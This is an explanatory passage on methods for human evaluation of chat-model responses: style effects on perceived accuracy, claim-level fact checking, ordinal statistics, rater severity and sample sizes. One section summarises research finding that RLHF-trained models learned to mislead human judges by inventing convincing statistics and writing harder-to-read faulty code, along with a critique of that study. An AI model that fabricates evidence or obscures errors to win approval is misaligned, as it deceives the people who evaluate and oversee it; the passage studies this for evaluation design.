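Style affects how true a response seems. According to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, psychologists have found that people more readily believe statements that are easy to take in, which the paper treats as a case of the halo effect. Chat models write fluently even when they are wrong. Yet studies in even leading medical journals measure factual correctness on Likert scales, as 9 of 19 sampled papers did.

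### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a response affects how many errors people find in it. Five chat models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some responses, a hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple words, or to use technical language. The other responses had no style instruction.

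Three groups of native English speakers, hired through Prolific, rated the 1,500 responses. One group marked whether each response contained each of seven types of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The third scored assertiveness and complexity, and their scores confirmed that the style instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

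| Style instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to hired raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The hired raters thought the assertive responses had the fewest errors, while the researchers found about twice as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones. The raters reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive responses, but at more than half their rate in cautious ones. Raters also missed most cases in which an assertive response misreported information from the prompt (they reported 2.6%, against the researchers' 19.3%). Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the raters reported.

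The researchers' figures are rough. They checked about 60 responses per style, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to about 6 and 14 responses with errors. They also left out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of responses. The remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Since the researchers knew what they were testing, they may have read some responses more critically than others.

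The study's design also explains part of the gap. Hosking and colleagues combined four raters' answers by majority, counting a tie as half an error. If each rater independently spots an error a quarter of the time, the combined rate is only 16%. Raters were paid £0.60 to check two responses and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few people can check the facts in two responses that quickly, regardless of the instructions about using Google.

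An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how little an overall score depends on truth. Raters marked ten types of error in 900 texts, and other raters scored the texts' overall quality. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misreported prompts had much smaller effects. Missed errors must explain some of this, because a response counts as correct if the raters missed its factual error, which makes the effect of factual errors look smaller. Still, nobody could use these overall scores to find the responses with false claims.

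Even when factuality is a separate question, other faults affect the ratings. Some of the pairs contained a response to a different prompt. Answering a different prompt doesn't make a response's claims less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but raters still marked more factual errors in those responses.

### Whether training on approval makes errors more convincing

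Overall quality scores in the Hosking study correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. If developers train a model on scores like these, it may learn to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained this way, was more assertive than a Cohere model with similar quality scores. But the two models differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training with a reward model described earlier. The researchers had people judge a model's answers before and after this training. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. For each task, this is how often people approved wrong answers:

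| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that people wrote for them. The 35 freelancers who judged the story questions had three minutes per question, although the stories would take about 15 minutes to read. With the reward in the first row, their verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

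Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. The critics repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

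They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not have people judge the new answers. Their objection therefore weakens the claim that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead. It doesn't change the original finding that people judging under a short time limit approved most of the wrong answers that came with a well-made argument.

### Checking claim by claim

A more reliable method is to split the response into separate claims and check each against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to short biographies by three chat systems. A language model drafted the list of claims, and people corrected it. Other people then compared each claim with Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is

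*f*(*y*) = (number of supported claims in response *y*) / (number of claims in *y*),

averaged over all the responses in which the model gave an answer.

A sentence is often too large a unit to rate for factuality. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Two people who checked the same claims agreed on 88 to 96% of them, depending on the system. Each response cost $4 to check. At the hourly rates Min and colleagues paid, that pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work on about 26 to 41 claims.

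Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a confident response makes these ten claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| She was born in 1867 | Supported |
| She studied at the University of Paris | Supported |
| She married Pierre Curie in 1895 | Supported |
| They discovered polonium | Supported |
| They discovered radium | Supported |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Supported |
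| She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics | Contradicted: it was in Chemistry |
| She wrote most of her thesis at night | Could not verify |
| She died in 1944 | Contradicted: she died in 1934 |

Seven of the ten claims have support, so the response scores 70%. Another response consists only of the sentence "Marie Curie was a scientist whose work people still remember." Both of its claims are true, so it scores 100%. Padding can also raise a score. Adding ten obvious truths, such as that Warsaw is in Poland, would bring the first response to 85% without correcting any errors.

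Refusals contain no claims, so Min and colleagues leave them out of the average. As with "not applicable" scores, this can favour a model that often refuses. The annotation guidelines in *MUCH* (2025) count a refusal as correct because it introduces no false claim. A fairer approach is to give refusals their own category, like the "not attempted" grade in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026).

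To penalize evasive answers, raters can also measure completeness with a content checklist like those described earlier. For Curie, the list might contain her birthplace, the years of her birth and death, polonium, radium, her two Nobel Prizes and her mobile X-ray units in the First World War. The confident response gets five of these eight facts right, or 63%, and the evasive one gets none. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* recommends counting facts this way because raters are likely to be more consistent than when they score completeness from 1 to 5.

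The two percentages should stay separate, like the factuality and completeness criteria. Response length still matters when comparing models. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and scored them with an automated checker. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. A model that writes longer responses can therefore look less accurate even if it gives the user more true information.

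The share of responses that contain any false claim is also worth reporting. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher et al., 2026) used an AI checker to score answers about news and politics from models available in May 2026. The checker marked 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims as false, but 41.1% of that model's responses contained at least one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 0.85% and 8.9%. The checker wrongly rejected some true claims, so these rates may be too high, but when responses are long, a small share of false claims clearly affects a much larger share of responses.

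### What to do with claims nobody can verify

The claim about Curie's thesis shows why raters need a "could not verify" option. In NewsBench, raters had to mark a claim true unless clear evidence contradicted it, which would give the Curie response 80%. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) counts inconclusive claims as unsupported in its final scoring, which would give it 70%. Leaving the claim out gives 7 out of 9, or 78%. Because the score depends on this choice, a study should report the share of unverified claims and not silently count them as supported or unsupported.

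The "unable to decide" option also needs a clear meaning. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), raters could choose it if a sentence made no claim, and they chose it in 25 of 120 cases. The researchers acknowledge that raters may have had various reasons, so the count doesn't show how often they looked for evidence and found none.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) has a better set of labels. Annotators marked claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and used other labels for opinions and claims they couldn't understand. They also rated each claim's importance and recorded the web address and passage they relied on. When annotators disagreed, a verdict with evidence took precedence over "not enough information", since one person may find a source that another missed.

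Two new annotators later relabelled 50 of these claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. But the new annotators received the passage the original annotator had found, so the figure measures agreement on what a passage means, which is much easier to reach than agreement after separate searches.

### Who is right when people and checkers disagree

Automated checkers that search for evidence can do well on simple claims. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies, and compared the majority verdict with those of three automated checkers. FActScore's checker, which uses one Wikipedia page, matched the majority verdict on 70% of claims. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, matched it on 84%. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which searches Wikipedia first and Google second, matched it on 89% and cost about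 $0.07 per response.

The low figure for FActScore's checker is mostly due to the source it used. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the Wikipedia page for the actor Lanny Flaherty didn't mention it. A person restricted to that page would probably have rejected the claim too.

Specialist claims are much harder for both people and automated checkers. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, whereas calling all of them unsupported would have scored 84%. SAFE matched the final labels on only 56% of claims in material of this kind.

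The specialists then reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with them. On the claims with known answers, the checker was right and the specialist wrong in 28% of cases, and the reverse was true in 16%. Specialists accepted the checker's verdict in four-fifths of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in about four-fifths of the cases where it was wrong. After two more rounds with better checkers, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%. They also spent more time on the disputed claims, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

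The result was similar for news claims. Specialists with fact-checking experience reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 on whether claims were true, compared with 0.72 on whether responses were politically neutral. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be, for example about whether "most states" say that the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI checker had called false and the specialists had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or had found a real problem with the wording. For example, one response said "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues don't report a similar review of claims that only the specialists had called false.

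In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model each rated whether cited sources fully supported a claim. The model was more lenient, accepting the claim in 85% of the disagreements. But these researchers could accept a claim only if the sources supported every part of it, while the NewsBench specialists had to accept anything that evidence didn't clearly contradict. A checker can seem too strict in one study and too lenient in another simply because the people it was compared with followed different rules.

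Ordinary annotators may also do worse than an automated checker on long factual responses. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a model with a search-based checking tool matched the reference labels more often than human annotators did. But agreement depends heavily on the set-up. Without the tool, changing only GPT-4o's prompt and how the program read its answers raised its agreement from 63% to 78%.

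### When the model knows more than its raters

As models improve, their remaining errors become harder for people to find, and raters may mark a correct answer wrong because it contradicts what they believe. A study's error rate then depends on the raters' accuracy as much as the model's.

Planted claims can show how large the problem is. Suppose raters catch a share *d* of planted errors and wrongly reject a share *r* of claims known to be true. If a share *e* of the model's claims is really false, the share that raters reject is

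*m* = *de* + *r*(1 − *e*), so *e* = (*m* − *r*) / (*d* − *r*).

If raters catch 60% of planted errors, reject 2% of true claims and reject 8% of a model's claims overall, about 10% of the model's claims are false. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own, which nobody can fully check. Hosking and colleagues' results also suggest that the share of errors that raters catch depends on tone, so a team comparing a confident model with a cautious one should plant errors in text that imitates each model's style.

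Reviewing an AI checker's evidence helps raters find errors they would have missed, but reviewing only disputed claims misses the errors that rater and checker share. Huang and colleagues reopened only disputed claims, so the 11% of known-answer claims that the specialist and the first checker both got wrong were not corrected in that round. Shared errors are more likely if the checker and the tested model come from the same developer. A team should therefore choose a checker from another developer and have people re-examine a random sample of undisputed claims.

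A literature search cannot verify some claims, such as a new scientific prediction that only an experiment could test. The accurate rating for these is "could not verify", however capable the model is. Calculations, code and formal proofs are easier to verify, because a program can often check them without relying on a rater's knowledge.

### A protocol for rating factuality

The following protocol suits a study with paid raters and responses of up to about 500 words. The times are starting points to adjust after a trial.

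1. **Prepare the claims.** Have a language model split each response, and have a person correct the list. Each claim should make one statement and be clear on its own ("the film" needs a title). Mark the claims that matter most to the user's question. If there are too many to check, sample from the whole response and not just the opening, since Min and colleagues found more errors in later parts.
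2. **Fix the sources.** Allow official records, reference works, peer-reviewed research and established news organisations. Ban chatbots and AI-written search summaries. A citation in the response counts only if the rater opens it and finds the claim there. Judge claims by what was known on the date of the response, and record the web address and passage for every verdict.
3. **Pay for enough time.** Allow about 30 seconds per claim on everyday topics, or 15 minutes for a response with 30 claims. Specialist claims need far more. DeepFact took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, so check a few important claims per response and allow up to 30 minutes for each.
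4. **Offer three verdicts.** These are "supported", "contradicted" and "could not verify". For the last one, ask whether the rater found no source, found conflicting sources, thought the claim too vague or lacked the expertise. Remove opinions from the list beforehand.
5. **Send hard claims to experts.** Experts should check medical, legal, financial and safety claims that could cause harm, and any claim that takes training to understand. They should also settle cases where a rater lacked the expertise or two raters reached opposite verdicts. Choose experts in the exact subject, and require them to look things up too.
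6. **Test the raters.** Make about a tenth of the claims ones with known answers, both true and false. Report how many errors raters caught and how many true claims they rejected.
7. **Show an AI checker's evidence last.** Raters should record their own verdict first and then review the evidence wherever the checker disagrees. Keep both verdicts.
8. **Report the results separately.** For each model, give the shares of supported, contradicted and unverified claims, the share of responses with a false claim about something important, the completeness score and the share of prompts it declined to answer.

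If a team can't check every response this way, it should check a random sample and drop the unaided factuality score for the rest. If it keeps that score, it should label it "perceived accuracy".

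## Analysing the scores

Five-point scores rank responses, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as big as the step from 4 to 5. Statisticians call such data ordinal. Averaging treats all the steps as equal, and researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether this does any harm.

### Averaging ordered categories

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every one that analysed ordinal data treated the levels as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or put two groups in the wrong order. Averaging several questions together doesn't solve the problem.

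The practice is also common in research on human–computer interaction. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests assumed equal steps. In 154 cases, the researchers used a "nonparametric" test, which many people choose in order to avoid such assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, so it treats a move from 1 to 2 as equal to a move from 4 to 5.

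Geoff Norman, an expert on research methods in medical education, defends averaging ratings in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*. He argues that studies since the 1930s have consistently found parametric tests reliable even when the data break their assumptions. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, also supports them, but suggests using samples about 25% larger than a continuous measurement would need.

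Recent studies that analysed ratings both as numbers and as ordered categories mostly reached the same conclusions each way. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), machine-written labels for concepts scored 0.47 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale, and they also did better in an ordinal analysis. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, reports that its conclusions were the same with ordinal models.

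According to the review *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, some experts accept parametric tests on rating-scale data if each group has at least five to ten observations and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Scores for chat responses often don't follow one, because they can crowd at the top of the scale, as HelpSteer2's coherence scores did.

Averages are most misleading when two models' scores have different shapes. Suppose model A gets a 4 on every prompt, while model B gets a 5 on 75% of the prompts and a 1 on the other 25%:

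| | Share scoring 1 | Share scoring 4 | Share scoring 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Model B | 25% | 0% | 75% | 4.0 |

If model A always scores 4, and model B scores 5 on 75% of prompts and 1 on the rest, both average 4.0. B would win 75% of pairwise comparisons, but A never fails. Which model is better depends on how harmful a failure is and how much more an excellent answer is worth than a good one. If a 1 is harmful enough to count as −3, B's average falls to 3.0 and A is better. If mainly excellent answers matter, and a 4 should count as only 3, A's average falls to 3.0 and B is better.

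*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking whether the ranking of models depends on the numbers assigned to the rating levels before comparing averages. The check uses the share of each model's responses that reached each level or a higher one. If one model's share is at least as large at every level, and larger at some, it has the better average whatever numbers the levels get, as long as higher levels get higher numbers. Here, A leads on "4 or better" by 100% to 75%, but B leads on "5" by 75% to 0%, so which model has the better average depends on the numbers chosen. With small samples, the lead can switch between levels by chance, and Schnuerch and colleagues provide a free web tool for weighing the evidence.

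### How ordinal regression works

Ordinal regression assumes that each rater's impression of a response can vary continuously, and that cutpoints divide this hidden range into the scale's levels. It estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the levels need not be equally spaced. It also estimates how far one model's responses lie above or below another's on the hidden range.

Syiem and Velloso explain cutpoints using a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of scores are 1, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that value. If another 15% are 2, the second cutpoint is at −0.67, with 25% of the curve below it. In practice, software estimates all the cutpoints and differences together.

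Suppose a first model's scores follow this pattern, with 20% at level 3, 30% at level 4 and 25% at level 5. Moving the curve up by half a standard deviation at a time, with the cutpoints fixed, gives these scores:

| Position of the curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 30% | 43% | 4.01 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 63% | 4.44 |

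Both improvements are the same size on the hidden range, but the first raises the average by 0.56 and the second by 0.43. The second raises it less because the model is already closer to the top of the scale. A team that looks only at averages might wrongly conclude that the model improved less the second time.

Ordinal regression has changed conclusions in several re-analyses. Syiem and Velloso re-analysed an experiment in which people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality by doing it or by watching an avatar. The original analysis showed no significant differences on any of nine workload questions. Using ordinal regression, they found that people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (*p* = 0.019) and more stress (*p* = 0.037) than people who did the task.

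That result is weaker than it looks because Syiem and Velloso made 27 comparisons, testing three groups of watchers against the active group on nine questions, and one or two should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The original analysis also tested for any difference among the four groups rather than comparing each group of watchers with the active group, so the change of method explains only part of the new result.

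In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of video captions, switching to an ordinal model moved one *p*-value from 0.056 to 0.018 and changed no other conclusion. The choice of model made more difference in the blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), which analyses star ratings of 30 films. The metric and ordinal models ranked the films quite differently, and the ordinal model put one film well above another that had a higher average rating.

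A reversal like this doesn't prove that the average was wrong. The film analysis let the spread of the hidden curve differ between films, and with different spreads an ordinal model can produce a strange ranking. Model C below is the last row of the table above, and model D has a higher but much wider curve:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score | Hidden average | Hidden spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
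| Model C | 1% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 63% | 4.44 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model D | 10% | 6% | 8% | 14% | 62% | 4.12 | 1.3 | 2 |

C has a larger share of responses at or above every level, yet D has the higher hidden average. The model fits D's many 1s and 5s with a wide curve, which places some of the 5s far above the top cutpoint. Nobody observed that extra quality, since 5 is the highest possible score, so a developer should choose C.

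Standard ordinal regression gives every chat model the same spread on the underlying scale, so models can differ only by a shift of the whole distribution. This doesn't suit a model that usually works but sometimes gives a broken response, because those failures affect only some of its scores.

Ordinal regression can also detect smaller differences. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordinal models to six sets of human ratings of machine-written text. They then used these models to simulate experiments comparing two systems, and counted how often each kind of analysis found the difference. An ordinal analysis of 50 texts did about as well as a standard analysis of 100. But the simulated scores fit the assumptions of the ordinal analysis because they came from an ordinal model, so the gain on real ratings may be smaller.

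A sensible routine is to publish the share of responses at each level beside every average and to use ordinal regression as a check. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on ordinal regression in R. If the averages and the regression disagree, the shares usually show why.

### Whether criteria carry separate information

If two criteria always get the same score, rating both gives no more information than rating one. Correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.85 in the first HelpSteer dataset and at 0.94 in HelpSteer2.

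Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other explains. In the first HelpSteer, the unrounded correlation between correctness and helpfulness gives 72.7%. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, so the last three added only about 0.3 percentage points. Those three criteria may still be worth rating. Verbosity, for example, correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, so it measures something that the helpfulness score leaves out.

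One explanation for the high correlation is that helpfulness depends on accuracy, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all responses are coherent. The other explanation is a halo effect, in which raters form one impression of a response and give both scores to match it.

Some of the rise in the correlation between helpfulness and correctness, from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, comes from HelpSteer2's responses varying more in quality. The standard deviation of helpfulness scores was 1.27, against 0.98 before, and a wider range of quality raises a correlation even if raters behave as before. If helpfulness scores had stayed just as scattered around the values predicted from correctness, the wider range alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.92.

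HelpSteer2's agreement figures suggest that raters' errors on the two criteria overlapped. Weighted kappa was 0.79 for both. Treating it as the reliability of one rater's scores, the average of three raters has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92.

Two scores with this reliability and independent errors can correlate at no more than 0.92, even if they measure the same quality. The reported correlation of 0.94 is only slightly above that limit, but the true limit is probably lower, because the team discarded ratings that disagreed, which inflated the kappa figures.

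Errors can overlap across criteria without a halo effect. A rater who misses a false claim will score the response too high on correctness, and also on helpfulness, because the answer would be useful if the claim were true.

To separate the two explanations, a team can change one quality of a response and hold the others fixed. For example, it can take 100 accurate, clear responses and make two altered versions of each. One version contains a false fact in place of a true one, in a sentence of the same length and style. The other keeps every claim but puts the sentences in a confusing order. Each rater sees only one version of a response, because anyone who saw two would notice the change. The average changes from the original might look like this (the numbers are invented):

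| Change to the response | Factuality | Clarity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false fact | −2.1 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Confusing order | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The false fact lowered the helpfulness score, as it should, because helpfulness really does depend on factuality. It hardly affected the clarity score. The confusing order lowered the factuality score by 0.7 although every claim was still true, which is a halo effect. Two people who won't rate the responses should check the edits before rating begins, because moving a sentence can change what "it" or "this" refers to and make a true claim false.

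Hosking and colleagues' experiment with confident wording, described earlier, was a less controlled test of this kind. Their style instructions made the models write new responses, so the number of errors changed along with the tone.

An easier check needs only ordinary data with at least two raters per response. It correlates one rater's correctness scores with *another* rater's helpfulness scores, so that no single person's impression affects both. If this correlation is 0.60 and two raters' scores on the same criterion correlate at 0.65, dividing the first by the second gives 0.92, so the criteria overlap almost completely even without individual halo effects. If the first correlation were 0.35, the ratio would be 0.54, and the criteria would be much more distinct than they might appear from one rater's scores. The check can't detect a bias that all raters share, such as trust in fluent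 writing.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo effects in the scores that language models gave to student essays. After he removed the effects of each essay's overall quality and each model's severity, the remaining variation in scores was still correlated across criteria. Asking for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its model raters judge one criterion at a time for this reason. The equivalent for human raters is to score a whole batch of responses for clarity before starting on factuality, or to use different raters for each criterion.

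A criterion can be useful even if it correlates highly with others. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74, which suggests only two or three underlying qualities, but each criterion still contributed to decisions about which work to accept. Before dropping a criterion, a team should read the responses where its score differs from the overall score by two points or more. If those differences point to real faults, the criterion is worth keeping.

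### Rater severity and the many-facet Rasch model

If some raters are stricter than others and the strict ones happen to score more of one model's responses, that model's average falls for no good reason. The many-facet Rasch model corrects for this by estimating quality and severity together. For two neighbouring levels, *k* − 1 and *k*, it sets

log( *P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁ ) = response quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − step threshold.

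*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater picks level *k*. A criterion's difficulty is high if good scores on it are rare, whatever the response. Severity is positive for strict raters and negative for lenient ones. The step thresholds are the ones whose order Sachdeva and Boudol checked.

For a small example, suppose one criterion has a difficulty of 0 and its four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All of model E's responses have a quality of 1.5 and all of model F's have a quality of 1.0, so E is better. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a severe one has a severity of +1. By accident, the severe rater gets most of E's responses:

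| | Lenient rater's average | Severe rater's average | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 4.67 (20 responses) | 3.46 (80 responses) | 3.70 |
| Model F | 4.48 (80 responses) | 3.00 (20 responses) | 4.18 |

Both raters score E higher than F, yet F's average is almost half a point higher. The formula explains this reversal. For the step from 3 to 4, it gives 1.5 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = 0 when the severe rater scores E, so a 4 is as likely as a 3. When the lenient rater scores F, it gives 1.0 − 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so a 4 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 3.

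To correct the scores, the team needs some responses that both raters have scored. On those responses, quality, difficulty and threshold are the same for both raters, so subtracting one rater's formula from the other's leaves only the difference in severity, which is 2. After removing that difference, E is 0.5 ahead whichever rater's scores the team uses. If the severe rater had scored only E and the lenient rater only F, the team couldn't tell whether E's low scores came from the rater's severity or the model's quality. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that collecting more data can't fix errors that come from a wrong statistical model. More scores from the same uneven assignment would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

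Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the Rasch model to ratings from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Fifteen raters had scored news summaries on four criteria. Some were clearly stricter or more lenient than the rest, and one, rater 10, mostly kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, the best model, T5, scored above the human-written summaries but below a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. After the correction for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than all the other models, including T5, and higher than the human-written summaries.

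There are two reasons to doubt this new ranking. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater lowered every system's average by about the same amount, and correcting for severity should have changed the ranking little. Second, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit the model separately for each system because they couldn't estimate one model for all systems at once. Separate fits can have different zero points, which would shift a system's corrected scores regardless of its quality. The study is more convincing for finding unusual raters than for ranking the models.

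Differences in severity are also easy to miss in the usual agreement figures. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve model raters' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), yet the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A constant difference between raters doesn't affect correlation, so a team should also compare raters' averages on the same set of responses.

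Raters differ in how they use the scale as well as in severity. Hashemi and colleagues found that people used a four-point scale for overall satisfaction in very different ways, though some of this variation must reflect the different conversations they read. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish allow for such habits by giving each rater separate thresholds, but this takes more data. Comparing the fitted model's predictions with the actual scores is also worthwhile, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for human and model raters.

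The simplest way to keep differences in rater severity from distorting a comparison of models is to give every rater the same number of responses from each model, ideally to the same prompts. Severity then cancels out, and a spreadsheet is enough for the analysis. The Rasch model is most useful when responses were assigned unevenly, or when a team wants to compare scores from different groups of raters who rated some of the same responses.

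### How many prompts a comparison needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If both models answer the same prompts, the number of prompts needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *g*²,

where *g* is the gap to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' scores. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and stand for the 5% risk and the 80% power. If the models answer different prompts, each group needs twice as many responses, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores themselves.

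The table uses a standard deviation of 1 for the paired differences and HelpSteer2's 1.27 for separate groups:

| Gap to detect | Paired: number of prompts | Separate groups: responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 784 | about 2,530 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 633 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 282 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 102 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of prompts needed. Pairing helps because a hard prompt tends to lower both models' scores, and taking the difference removes that shared effect. It helps more when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.27 and the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.69. If it were only 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 1,770 prompts. A pilot with 50 prompts gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the differences to use in the formula.

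The number of responses needed also differs by criterion. HelpSteer2's coherence scores had a standard deviation of 0.65, so by the same formula, detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 660 responses per group. But the ceiling that reduces the spread also shrinks the gaps between models, so the smaller sample doesn't make coherence a better criterion for finding differences.

Many published studies are too small to detect small differences. Howcroft and Rieser cite a survey in which the median study of generated text used 100 items. With 100 paired prompts and a standard deviation of 1, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28, but it could easily miss a gap of 0.2.

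### Ratings that share a prompt or a rater

The formulas assume that every observation is independent. Ratings of responses to the same prompt usually aren't, because they share its difficulty. Suppose a team estimates one model's average from 200 prompts with five responses each, and scores within a prompt correlate at 0.5. The 1,000 ratings contain only as much information as

1,000 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 333

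independent ones. A program that treats them as 1,000 will report far too small a margin of error. For a comparison of two models, the easiest remedy is to average all the ratings of each model on each prompt, take one difference per prompt, and use only those differences in the test.

Raters cause a similar problem that more prompts can't solve. Even if each rater scores both models equally often, one may like the first model's style and another may dislike it. Suppose these preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across raters. With four raters, their average preference has a standard error of 0.3/√4, or 0.15, however many prompts they score. The study can show what those four people prefer, but it can't establish that readers in general see a gap of 0.1 points. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take at least 71 raters, even with unlimited prompts.

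Howcroft and Rieser recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between systems while allowing for the habits of each rater and the peculiarities of each text. In the notation of the R package lme4, it looks like this:

`rating ~ system + (system|participant) + (system|item)`

The first term after the tilde is the difference between the systems. The terms in brackets let the baseline and the gap between the systems vary by rater and by text. Howcroft and Rieser prefer an ordinal version. With only four or five raters, the program can't estimate how much raters vary, so the team should also show each rater's result separately.

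### Testing several criteria

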